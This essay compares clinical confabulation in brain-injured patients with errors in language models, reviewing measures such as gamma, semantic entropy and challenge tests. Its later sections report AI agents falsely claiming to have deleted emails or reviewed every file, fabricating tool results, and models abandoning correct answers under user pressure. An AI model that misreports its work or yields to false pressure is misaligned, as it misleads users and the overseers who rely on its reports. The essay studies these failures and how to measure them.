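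Calibration can improve without any improvement in sensitivity. If the person lowered every rating by 25 points, his average confidence would match his accuracy, but gamma and the type 2 area would not change. If he rated every answer at 50%, he would be perfectly calibrated, but no one could tell from his ratings which four answers to trust.

Gamma and the type 2 area both depend on accuracy. They tend to be higher when questions are easier, so a fair comparison requires subjects with similar accuracy, much as Kopelman needed people with similarly weak memories.

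### A clinical typology applied to a small model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies Kopelman's distinction to a language model. A model that refuses two thirds of its questions can have the same accuracy as one that confidently invents answers to two thirds, so the paper measures three features of confabulation to tell them apart.

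| Clinical feature | Measurement | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident delivery | Token-level entropy | The number of ways to word the same answer |
| Elaborate, story-like answers | Elaboration ratio | The length and style of the training examples |
| Failed self-monitoring | Gap between self-reported and actual confidence | How the prompt asks for the self-report |

The experiment tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. The experiment used 200 answers to general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection and compared the model with its reasoning switched on and off.

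With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. The paper classes 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulations, which are confident, elaborate and coherent, and 37% as provoked confabulations, which are briefer wrong answers. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning on and 3% with it off.

Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, as the Confabulation Battery does, would reveal the large change from refusing to answering without any clinical typology. With reasoning off, the model attempted 31% of the questions and got about a tenth of those right. With reasoning on, it attempted them all and got 17% right. Reasoning produced more right answers and many more wrong ones, rather like the patients who recalled more real words and more false ones. Under the scoring rule that penalizes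 wrong answers, reasoning would raise the score only if the penalty were below about a quarter of a point.

The typology's own contribution is the finer division of the failures. An automatic classifier sorted the answers into six categories, and it agreed with 50 hand-labelled examples at a kappa of .71. Kappa is the amount of agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that would be possible:

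κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce 25% agreement, for example, a kappa of .71 means the program and the person agreed on about 39 of the 50 examples. Researchers conventionally call this level of agreement substantial. With so few examples, the true kappa could plausibly be from about .55 to .85. Kappa shows only that the program applies the categories much as a person would, not that clinicians use the same categories.

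### Whether the three measurements mean the same thing in a model

Every answer in the experiment responds to a trivia question, so by Kopelman's definition even the confabulations labelled "spontaneous" are provoked. "Elaborate" and "brief" would describe the two categories more accurately. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* points out that clinicians learn about spontaneous confabulation mainly from the patient's history. But they can measure the provoked kind with a set of questions.

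The clinical examples also involve a different kind of memory from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. Kopelman's patients recalled a story they had just heard, and AB talked about her own family. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* is a closer clinical counterpart because it tested whether confabulation extends to general knowledge. It had people check misleading statements, such as one that puts Moses in charge of the Ark. Healthy people sometimes accept this statement even though they know it was Noah.

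Entropy, the proxy for confident delivery, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a probability of .90 and "Sydney" .08. If a single other token has the remaining .02, the entropy is about 0.54 bits. It would be the same if the two cities changed places, because the formula does not depend on which answer is true. That is appropriate for a measure of confidence, but a reader sees only the text, and the confidence expressed there may not match the entropy. A model can write "I'm not sure, but it might be Sydney" with low entropy at almost every token, because the opening is a stock phrase. It can also state a fact flatly with high entropy, because there are several natural ways to word it. Token entropy may therefore be a poor guide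 to expressed confidence, which is what a clinician judges in a patient.

If the paper's "actual confidence" also comes from token probabilities, the third measurement compares a model's self-reported confidence with those probabilities, not with whether its answer was correct. A model that reported 95% confidence, gave its answer a probability of .95 and was wrong would show no gap. Yet it would resemble the confabulating patients Gilboa and colleagues described, who felt sure, said they were sure and were mistaken. The gap may detect inconsistency between the two signals, but detecting failed self-monitoring in the clinical sense requires checking confidence against accuracy.

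Elaboration is the weakest of the three. A long, orderly story from a patient suggests that he constructed it to fit his beliefs, as HW did with the adopted children. A distilled model was trained on long, orderly examples and will write in that style whether or not it has learned the answer. Its developers could shorten its answers by training it on shorter examples, without teaching it any more facts.

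Distillation may also explain some of the result. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five larger models trained to reason by imitation alone. On two sets of factual questions, the average accuracy of all five was lower than that of the models they were built from, by 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points. Models that learned first by imitation and then by trial and error on problems with checkable answers became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.0% on TriviaQA, against 76.8% for the comparable model without reasoning. Training by imitation alone also damaged calibration, making the probability a model gave its answer a worse guide to whether the answer was right. Using token probabilities to measure confidence is therefore especially doubtful for distilled models.

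The small model also answered very few questions correctly. If half of the 200 answers came from each condition, the 3% accuracy with reasoning off is three right answers. Any estimate of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones would depend on the ratings of those three.

### Stated uncertainty in larger models

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem with entropy by classing a wrong answer as confident if its wording expresses no uncertainty. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two question sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again with different wording and instructions. They call the error a confabulation if the model never gave the right answer and never expressed uncertainty. This is nearly the opposite of the definition in the work on semantic entropy, where a confabulation is an answer that changes arbitrarily.

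When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations in this sense and 2% counted as expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. In both cases, the model corrected each of the remaining errors under at least one variation.

Adding a single instruction thus changed how about a third of the errors were classified. The models' usual behaviour may have changed less, because a question left the confabulation category if a model expressed uncertainty in just one of many attempts. Still, a tester who reports that a model is "confidently wrong" needs to report whether the prompt made it easy to express uncertainty. Results also depended on the setting in the ICML experiment, where the same weights produced mostly refusals in one condition and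 none in the other.

Expressed uncertainty also affects automatic methods for detecting false output. Seven uncertainty-based methods gave their highest scores, on average, to answers in which the model had already expressed doubt. When the model was invited to say "I don't know", they missed about half of the remaining confabulations, though results varied widely between methods. Methods that relied on the wording of the answer were worst at finding confabulations. Signals from inside the network worked better, so they are worth measuring, but separately from the confidence a reader sees.

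Few researchers separate fluency and confidence from accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of recent papers with "hallucination" in the title define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

Gamma and the type 2 area avoid much of this confusion because they need only a rating and a mark for each answer. A tester can ask a model to rate every answer from 0 to 100, calculate both measures as for a patient, and then repeat the calculation with token probabilities in place of the ratings. If the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones and the ratings do not, the model's output distribution contains information that its stated confidence leaves out. A clinician could not reach the equivalent conclusion by talking to a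 patient. It is harder to diagnose a faulty feeling of rightness in a model. In patients, that diagnosis rests on comparisons with people whose memory is similarly poor but who do not confabulate, whereas a model's poor ratings may mean only that its training seldom rewarded accurate ones.

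## Asking again and challenging the answer

Instead of relying on confidence ratings, a tester can ask the same question again later or tell the subject that the answer was wrong. An answer that comes from a lasting memory or habit should stay the same when the question is repeated, while one made up on the spot will probably change.

### The same patients a year later

Dalla Barba and colleagues gave the Confabulation Battery to their 13 patients a second time, after an average of 12.3 months, and compared the two sets of answers question by question. They call a confabulation persistent if the patient confabulates on the same question again, and consistent if the second confabulation is of the same type, such as a habit presented as a particular event. Of the original confabulations, 44.7% persisted, and 72.9% of those were consistent, so about a third were followed by a confabulation of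 the same type. CA, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome whom Dalla Barba's group described in 1990, had corresponding rates of 91% and 78%.

If patients confabulated on random questions, about 18% of the first session's confabulations would persist by chance, because confabulations made up 18% of all answers in the second session. The actual rate was more than twice that, but part of the excess arises because patients confabulate more on some kinds of question. For example, a patient who confabulates on a random half of the episodic questions in each session will average 50% persistence on them. Consistency is better evidence. Given how common each type of confabulation was, two unrelated ones would be of the same type about 24% of the time, far below the observed 72.9%. Even this baseline is rough, because patients are more likely to describe a habit when asked about yesterday than when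 asked about 1789.

Dalla Barba and colleagues conclude that patients do not confabulate at random and tend to give the same response each time. The second claim goes further than the data, because the researchers compared types of confabulation rather than the answers themselves. A patient would count as consistent if he said one year that he had gone to work the day before, and the next year that he had eaten dinner at home as usual.

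Still, many of the false answers seem to come from something lasting. Old routines are the obvious candidate, since habits were the most common type. The patients were amnesic, so they are unlikely to have remembered what they said a year earlier and repeated it. But when Schnider's group followed eight confabulating patients for more than three years, seven eventually stopped. Dalla Barba's sample probably overstates how long confabulation lasts, because patients who recover quickly are less likely to enter a study that begins, on average, 16 months after the injury.

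### Wrong answers that change from sample to sample

Retesting is easier with a language model than with a patient, because the tester can clear the context window and run the same prompt again with no trace of the first answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses this procedure to find confabulations, which it defines as wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. By that definition, a patient who gave the same false answer every time would not be confabulating.

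Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. The program samples several answers to a question, ten in most of the paper's experiments. A second model then sorts them by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster *c*, the semantic entropy is

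SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

The simplest version uses the share of the samples in each cluster as *P*(*c*). If four of ten answers have one meaning, three have another and three have a third, then

SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09 nats.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one cluster with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. This holds whether the answers are all true or all false, so measuring entropy does not detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

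Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy, which also rises when only the wording varies. This was a good result for the models of 2024, and it suggests that many of their errors changed when the question was asked again. The paper states that the method does not help with systematic errors. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief, but a consistent answer may still be wrong.

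How stable an answer looks also depends on the temperature, a setting with no equivalent in clinical tests. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so nearly every answer is consistent. A persistence rate for a model therefore means little unless the tester also reports the temperature.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the answer was wrong and all the samples agreed with it, they called it a self-consistent error. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models from the same families, but they made about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors.

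Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers well, with areas under the curve of .82 to .92. For self-consistent errors, the area fell to between .36 and .54. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since an error with no variation has an entropy of 0 and cannot rank above any right answer. The other methods also got worse, including one that asks the model whether its own answer is true and one that uses token probabilities, and this is more informative.

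Tan and colleagues propose using a second model to help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. They therefore trained a small classifier on the second model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes the first model's answer, and combined its output with that of a classifier trained on the first model. When they trained and tested the classifiers on the same question set, the areas for self-consistent errors rose from .75–.86 to .81–.93. Clinicians similarly check a patient's story with a relative, who is unlikely to have the same false memory.

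Detectors that use only a model's outputs have made less progress. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested 13 methods on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, all the samples fell into a single cluster in 39% to 99% of the cases where a model gave false output. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had areas under the curve of only .48 to .62. A score based on token probabilities, averaged over the samples, did better, at .56 to .81. But many repeated errors also had high token probabilities, and in the worst set, 56% of the repeated errors looked more certain than the typical right answer.

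Some of these errors may have been less uniform than they appeared. Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by a numerical similarity score, which can group two answers that differ in one name or figure. On financial summaries, where the 99% occurred, a measure that kept degrees of similarity reached .75 for GPT-5.4 while standard semantic entropy stayed at chance, so the samples evidently differed in ways the clustering missed. Clustering can also separate answers that belong together. In the original work on semantic entropy, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

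The strongest current models have few unstable errors left on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four variants in a family right on four tries each, which requires 16 right answers out of 16. The average for the five models on this measure was 85.8%.

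Some fall is unavoidable when a single error in 16 tries counts as failure, but its size indicates whether the errors are random or concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right with a probability of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual score was 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated on a few questions. It got about 2.1% of the questions wrong four times out of four, which accounts for nearly all of its 2.2% error rate. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, such questions account for only about half of the errors. Asking again would therefore expose many of Flash-Lite's mistakes but almost none of Astra's.

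In Dalla Barba's terms, these figures measure persistence but not consistency, because a model can be wrong every time in different ways. Most of the errors were not failures of memory, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. About 8% of the wrong answers were closer to the patients' habits. In these, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details Kelly and colleagues had changed.

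### Confronting patients with the evidence

Relatives often try to correct a confabulating patient, usually without success. The patient may defend the false memory with another one, as HW did when he said his grown children were adopted. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) tested whether systematic correction works better. All 20 patients, at a hospital in Granada, had confabulated for at least three months without improving and had acted on their confabulations.

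Ten patients received nine sessions of treatment over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session the patient studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories or photographs from their own life, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then corrected every error, showing the original item again so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. She also told patients that not answering was better than guessing. To measure the effect, Triviño and colleagues gave both groups three sessions with different material and no feedback, before and after the three weeks.

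| Average per patient | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Confabulations fell by almost three quarters in the treated group and rose in the waiting group. Treated patients left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before and gave almost twice as many correct answers, so the drop did not come from staying silent. They also made half as many errors about the source of what they recalled. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and they improved too. Relatives and therapists reported that nine of the ten treated patients stopped acting on false memories altogether in daily life.

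Scores for learning and recall on standard memory tests did not improve significantly. Triviño and colleagues therefore suggest that the patients could still check their memories but had not been doing so, because they felt no doubt about them. This fits the faulty feeling of rightness that Gilboa and Moscovitch described. Three weeks also seems too short to repair a damaged ability.

The effect is large, but the trial has several weaknesses. The head of the department assigned patients to groups by order of referral, and later by where they lived, instead of at random. The therapist knew who was in which group. Triviño and colleagues analysed the results from the first six patients in each group before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only after they had the results. Waiting patients received no comparable attention from a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from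 regular memory practice. Only five patients took part in later follow-ups.

Correcting a language model in conversation does not have such a lasting effect. Unless the chatbot stores the correction or its developer trains the model on it, the next conversation starts with the old error. Challenging a model therefore tests how it weighs what the user says but does not work as a treatment.

### Contradicting a user who is right

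*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a blog post by shubhamg, reports a preregistered experiment in which a model defended a false version of events. shubhamg asked Claude models about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry denies watching the soap opera *Melrose Place* and then takes a lie-detector test. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. In a message full of typing errors, the user correctly said that Jerry was the one hiding his taste for *Melrose Place*. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user that this was wrong in 19 of 30 runs. One of these replies told a coherent but false story, much like a confabulating patient's, in which George took the test, had a police officer girlfriend called Gwen and was coached by Jerry.

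When asked simply which character took the test, Opus 4.8 gave a wrong answer once in 180 runs, so it did not lack the information. Most of the difference seems to come from the messy wording. In a smaller comparison, it contradicted the user in 5 of 8 runs when the message was messy and in 1 of 8 when it was tidy. Messy wording had no such effect on five better-known facts. The next model, Opus 5, contradicted the user in only 2 of 30 runs.

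The opposite fault, agreeing too readily with the user, can look like knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never contradicted the user over the messy message, and in 31 of 36 runs it correctly said that the story was about Jerry. But it was wrong all 36 times when the user gave no hint and asked which character took the test, so its correct answers came from agreeing with a user who happened to be right.

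These results come mostly from one question about one television episode, and other Claude models did much of the grading. They show that the fault exists and that a small change in wording can produce or remove it, but they cannot show how common it is.

### Giving up a right answer

Machine learning researchers have studied the other fault more, under the name sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. They then showed each model correct solutions from a supposed student, who insisted that they were wrong and that friends, the professor and the textbook all had a different result. Individual models rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of these correct solutions despite having solved the same problems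 themselves.

Counting only problems the model had solved rules out simple ignorance. It does not show that pressure caused the rejections, because Apostolakis and colleagues never showed the models correct work with a neutral question. A model that tends to find fault with any solution would get the same score. The student's message also provides some evidence, since a human tutor who heard that the professor and the answer key both disagreed would have good reason to check again, though not to invent an error.

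In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), six models judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive, and false pressure lowered their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average. When a model changed its answer, it was about three times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. A model that starts with 75% of its answers right has three times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct, so changing answers at random would produce the same ratio.

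The two faults can occur in the same model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured the confidence of Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview with and without a record of their first answer. The models became more confident in an answer they had already chosen and resisted changing it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with them, compared with advice that agreed. Testers cannot run the same experiment on people, because people would remember their first answer.

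### Why a challenge test needs four cells

Psychologists use the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales to study how people respond to questioning, including when their answers are challenged. According to *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, the tester reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The tester then tells the person that they made mistakes and asks all 20 questions again. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* says that everyone is told this, however well they did. A score called Shift counts the changed answers to measure how easily a person gives way, but someone who corrects real mistakes can get the same score as someone who abandons right answers.

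To tell these apart, a tester needs to know whether the subject was right before the challenge and whether the challenger is right. For a model, the tester can find the first by asking the question plainly in a separate conversation. Two crude policies show what happens when a test leaves out some of the four combinations:

| Model's answer when asked plainly | User's claim | Final answer if the model always agrees | Final answer if the model never changes |
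|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score if users only make false claims against right answers, and a model that always agrees gets one if users only correct wrong answers. Cases where the model and the user are both right are still useful because Opus 4.8 failed them, even though either of these policies would pass. Cases where both are wrong, such as when a user replaces one false date with another, show whether the model checks the claim or just exchanges one error for another, and the best reply may be "I don't know".

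The most useful comparison is between how often a model changes a wrong answer when the user is right and how often it changes a right answer when the user is wrong. If both rates are 40%, the model has a response bias towards yielding and is not distinguishing good challenges from bad ones. If they are 90% and 10%, it is responding to more than the user's disagreement.

Few evaluations cover all four cells. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines regressive sycophancy (changing a right answer to a wrong one) and progressive sycophancy (the reverse), but concentrates on the first. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes models that abandon a right answer from those that never had one, which matters in languages a model handles poorly. Its four categories depend on whether the model is right at first and whether it later gives way, but not on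 whether the user is right.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores both stubbornness and sycophancy, and separates bare pressure from supporting information. This distinction matters because Triviño's patients changed their answers after seeing the original material, not merely after hearing that they were wrong. However, the test excludes questions the model got wrong at first, and its supporting information is deliberately false, so a model that keeps a true answer despite a false document counts as stubborn. That scoring is reasonable if the model was told to answer from the document, but it does not measure whether the model will admit a mistake.

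*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) checks that a model can solve each item, then tests the item under 13 conditions of pressure. It finds that yielding depends on the kind of pressure as well as the task and the model. With maximum reasoning, models gave correct answers where they had previously deferred to the user. More reasoning did not stop Opus 4.8 from contradicting the *Seinfeld* fan, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation but has nothing to check a half-remembered scene against.

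Scoring the replies takes more care than counting changed answers. shubhamg's first scoring program checked whether Jerry or George was named first. It marked as correct 12 of the 13 replies in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly told the user that the story was about Elaine or Kramer, because those replies mentioned Jerry while rejecting him.

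## Rating confabulation in everyday behaviour

A battery of questions samples only provoked confabulation, because the psychologist decides when the patient speaks and about what. Moscovitch's patient who kept trying to leave the hospital for home in the evening might have seemed unremarkable in a morning test. Nurses are the most likely to see such behaviour.

### The Nijmegen–Venray Confabulation List

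The Nijmegen–Venray Confabulation List is a 20-item form on which carers rate what a patient says and does in daily life. Rensen, Oudman and colleagues (2021), in *Confabulations in Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome*, tested it on 252 patients in a Dutch clinic and four nursing homes. Nursing staff who knew the patient well completed it in five to ten minutes. Each item has a score from 1 to 5, and a higher score means more confabulation. The table shows some of the items, with averages from a group of 28 patients.

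| What the carer judges | Average score | Group of items |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient correctly say what he did yesterday? | 3.46 | Provoked |
| Does he know the date and time? | 2.82 | Provoked |
| Does he tell false stories unprompted? | 2.52 | Severity of spontaneous |
| Does he claim appointments that do not exist? | 1.66 | Spontaneous |
| Does he act on a confabulation, such as waiting at the door for someone? | 1.37 | Spontaneous |
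| Does he report visitors who never came? | 1.30 | Spontaneous |
| Does he believe he is somewhere else? | 1.38 | Distorted sense of reality |
| Does he admit it when he cannot remember? | 2.92 | Dropped |

The low average ratings for acting on a confabulation and for imaginary visitors suggest that most patients seldom showed either behaviour, so a short test session would usually miss both.

The groups come from a factor analysis, which finds items on which patients' scores rise and fall together. Rensen and colleagues expected three groups but found four, which accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings. Provoked confabulation accounted for 34.6%, spontaneous confabulation for 14.0%, its severity for 7.1% and a distorted sense of reality for 5.3%. Because no single factor underlay all the items, they dropped the total score.

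They see this as support for treating provoked and spontaneous confabulation as distinct, but the support is modest. They acknowledge that they wrote the items to capture that distinction. They also tested the four-factor model on the same patients in whom they had found it. And two items in the severity group, whether the patient confabulates spontaneously and how often, are nearly the same question.

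Another weakness of the provoked items is that most of them measure whether the patient answers correctly, so a patient who says he has forgotten yesterday may score as badly as one who invents a visit to his mother. The Confabulation Battery records those two replies separately. The list originally included an item about admitting to forgetting, but patients with a more distorted sense of reality seemed to admit it more often. Rensen and colleagues thought this implausible and deleted the item.

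### Agreement between carers

Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies (2018), in *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, review an earlier study of the list in which two carers rated each patient. In Korsakoff patients, the carers' agreement was .79 for spontaneous confabulation but only .50 for provoked confabulation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement may be lower for provoked confabulation because only the carer who asks a patient about yesterday hears the answer, whereas everyone on the ward can notice spontaneous confabulation, such as a patient packing his bags.

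The carers knew the diagnoses. This could have inflated the difference between the Korsakoff patients and a comparison group with milder alcohol-related impairment, because carers expect people with Korsakoff's syndrome to confabulate. Knowing the diagnoses cannot explain why two carers ranked patients within the Korsakoff group similarly, since those patients all had the same diagnosis. However, carers who work together may have discussed the patients, which could have increased their agreement.

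The ratings had almost no correlation with confabulations on a 64-question version of the Confabulation Battery (.01 for spontaneous confabulation and .15 for provoked). They correlated more strongly with the Provoked Confabulation Test, in which patients make up a story from pictures and later try to recall it (.48 for spontaneous and .39 for provoked). These figures are imprecise because they come from fewer than thirty Korsakoff patients, but they give little reason to think that the Battery can replace observation on the ward.

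### Word-list intrusions as a substitute

Counting a patient's intrusions on a word list, as Schnider's group did, is quicker than either method. Rensen, Oosterman and colleagues checked whether these intrusions reflect what carers see in *Intrusions and provoked and spontaneous confabulations on memory tests in Korsakoff's syndrome*. Fifty-one Korsakoff patients heard a 16-word shopping list five times and tried to recall it after each reading, after a second list and after a 20-minute delay. Carers rated the same patients on the Nijmegen–Venray Confabulation List.

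The patients averaged 18 intrusions each. Intrusions as a proportion of the words recalled correlated at .17 with rated provoked confabulation and .15 with rated spontaneous confabulation, neither statistically significant. About two thirds of the intrusions belonged to a category on the list, such as a fruit that was not among the words, which is an easy mistake to make. Intrusions unrelated to the list had slightly higher correlations, .20 for both kinds of confabulation, but these were not significant either.

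A sample of 51 cannot rule out a true correlation of about .4. Disagreement between carers also weakens any correlation with their ratings. If agreement on provoked confabulation is .50, even a perfect measure of it would correlate at only about .71 with one carer's score. Still, .17 is far below .71, and a clinician could not predict a patient's behaviour on the ward from the number of intrusions.

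Schnider's group had linked intrusions to better recall, whereas Rensen and colleagues found that patients rated higher for provoked confabulation had worse memories, with a correlation of −.37. The findings are compatible if intrusions and ratings measure different things. But part of the correlation with ratings is inevitable, because a patient with a poor memory cannot correctly say what he did yesterday.

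The carers' ratings also showed only half of Schnider's double dissociation. Seven patients produced only provoked confabulations, but every patient who confabulated spontaneously also did so when questioned. This pattern could reflect two separate disorders or a single disorder with milder and more severe forms.

### Invented autobiography

Sets of trivia questions for language models are roughly like word lists for patients, in that both are quick to score but differ from ordinary use. The closest equivalent of a carer's rating is a rating of transcripts from ordinary use.

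Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, looked for false claims that a model made about its own life. A language model has no childhood or pets, so a rater can recognise claims about them as false without asking a relative.

Chen's first count of invented personal history was close to zero, because the conversations pressed the model for emotional support but did not invite it to talk about itself. In other conversations, the user described a personal experience and asked the model to share one of its own. A reasoning model then invented a past in its written reasoning on 39% of turns and in its replies on 36%. It claimed to have pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, and a recent breakup.

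The rate was 22% with a plain assistant prompt, so role-play instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour. Telling the model that it had no personal past reduced the rate from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule, added as a placebo, did not have this effect, so the reduction depended on the content of the instruction.

A single instruction is unlikely to cure a confabulating patient, since even Triviño's treatment took nine sessions. The model had probably picked up the human convention of answering one story with another, and could drop it when told to. Its inventions fall between provoked and spontaneous confabulation, because the user asked it to reply in kind but did not ask it to invent a breakup.

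### Actions that never happened

Many models now work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Their transcripts record each step, so a rater can compare what an agent did with what it reported. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clear out a Gmail account. It used up its quota of queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

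Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents misreport their work when their tools function normally. They gave twelve models up to five reviewing jobs each, such as checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and ran each job 20 times. The files always fitted in the context window, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. A program counted a file as touched if the model had received at least one line found only in that file.

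By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In 27.5% it left the gap unmentioned, and in 19.6% it admitted to it. The results for four of the models show how much the style of misreporting varied:

| Model | Incomplete runs out of 100 | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
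|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The last three columns are percentages of the incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and unmentioned gaps as misleading, and by that measure Opus 5 did best of the twelve models. But only the false claims could be confabulations, because leaving a gap unmentioned is not a false statement, and Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file.

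Developers' own tests can give very different figures. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June system card reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of all its runs. Both figures can be right because the tasks differed. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims of completed tasks than previous models.

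The software around the model partly causes some invented actions. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 paper on 13 models, found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of failed runs, depending on the model. When commercial models failed without using a tool, they had nearly always written the tool request and the final answer together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request.

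Agents also invent results when a tool fails. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), they either stated a value they did not have or made up a reason for withholding it in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. When the signal was clear, agents reported the failure honestly. When the prompt included an extra sentence naming a way to report failure, dishonest answers fell about tenfold.

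Users' complaints are another source of evidence, and they are more like carers' reports than controlled tests are. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of user-reported failures involved an agent claiming to have done something it had not. This is a share of reported failures, not of all tasks, and it excludes every false claim that a user believed.

### How well observation scales transfer

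A carer's rating is evidence of how a patient behaves on the ward, and a rating of transcripts can be the same kind of evidence about a model. The evidence about models is better in some ways. A nurse sees only part of a patient's day and remembers only part of that, while a full transcript preserves every message and tool call. It also records who wrote what, so raters can see when a model treats its own text as the user's. Several raters can read the same transcript without knowing which model produced it.

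A rater can still be biased when the model's name is hidden. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the agents' reports and told it which files each agent had missed. This could have affected how it read a vague sentence such as "I reviewed the repository", much as knowing a patient's diagnosis could affect a nurse's ratings. One remedy would be to have a rater list the claims in each report first, then have a program compare them with the record.

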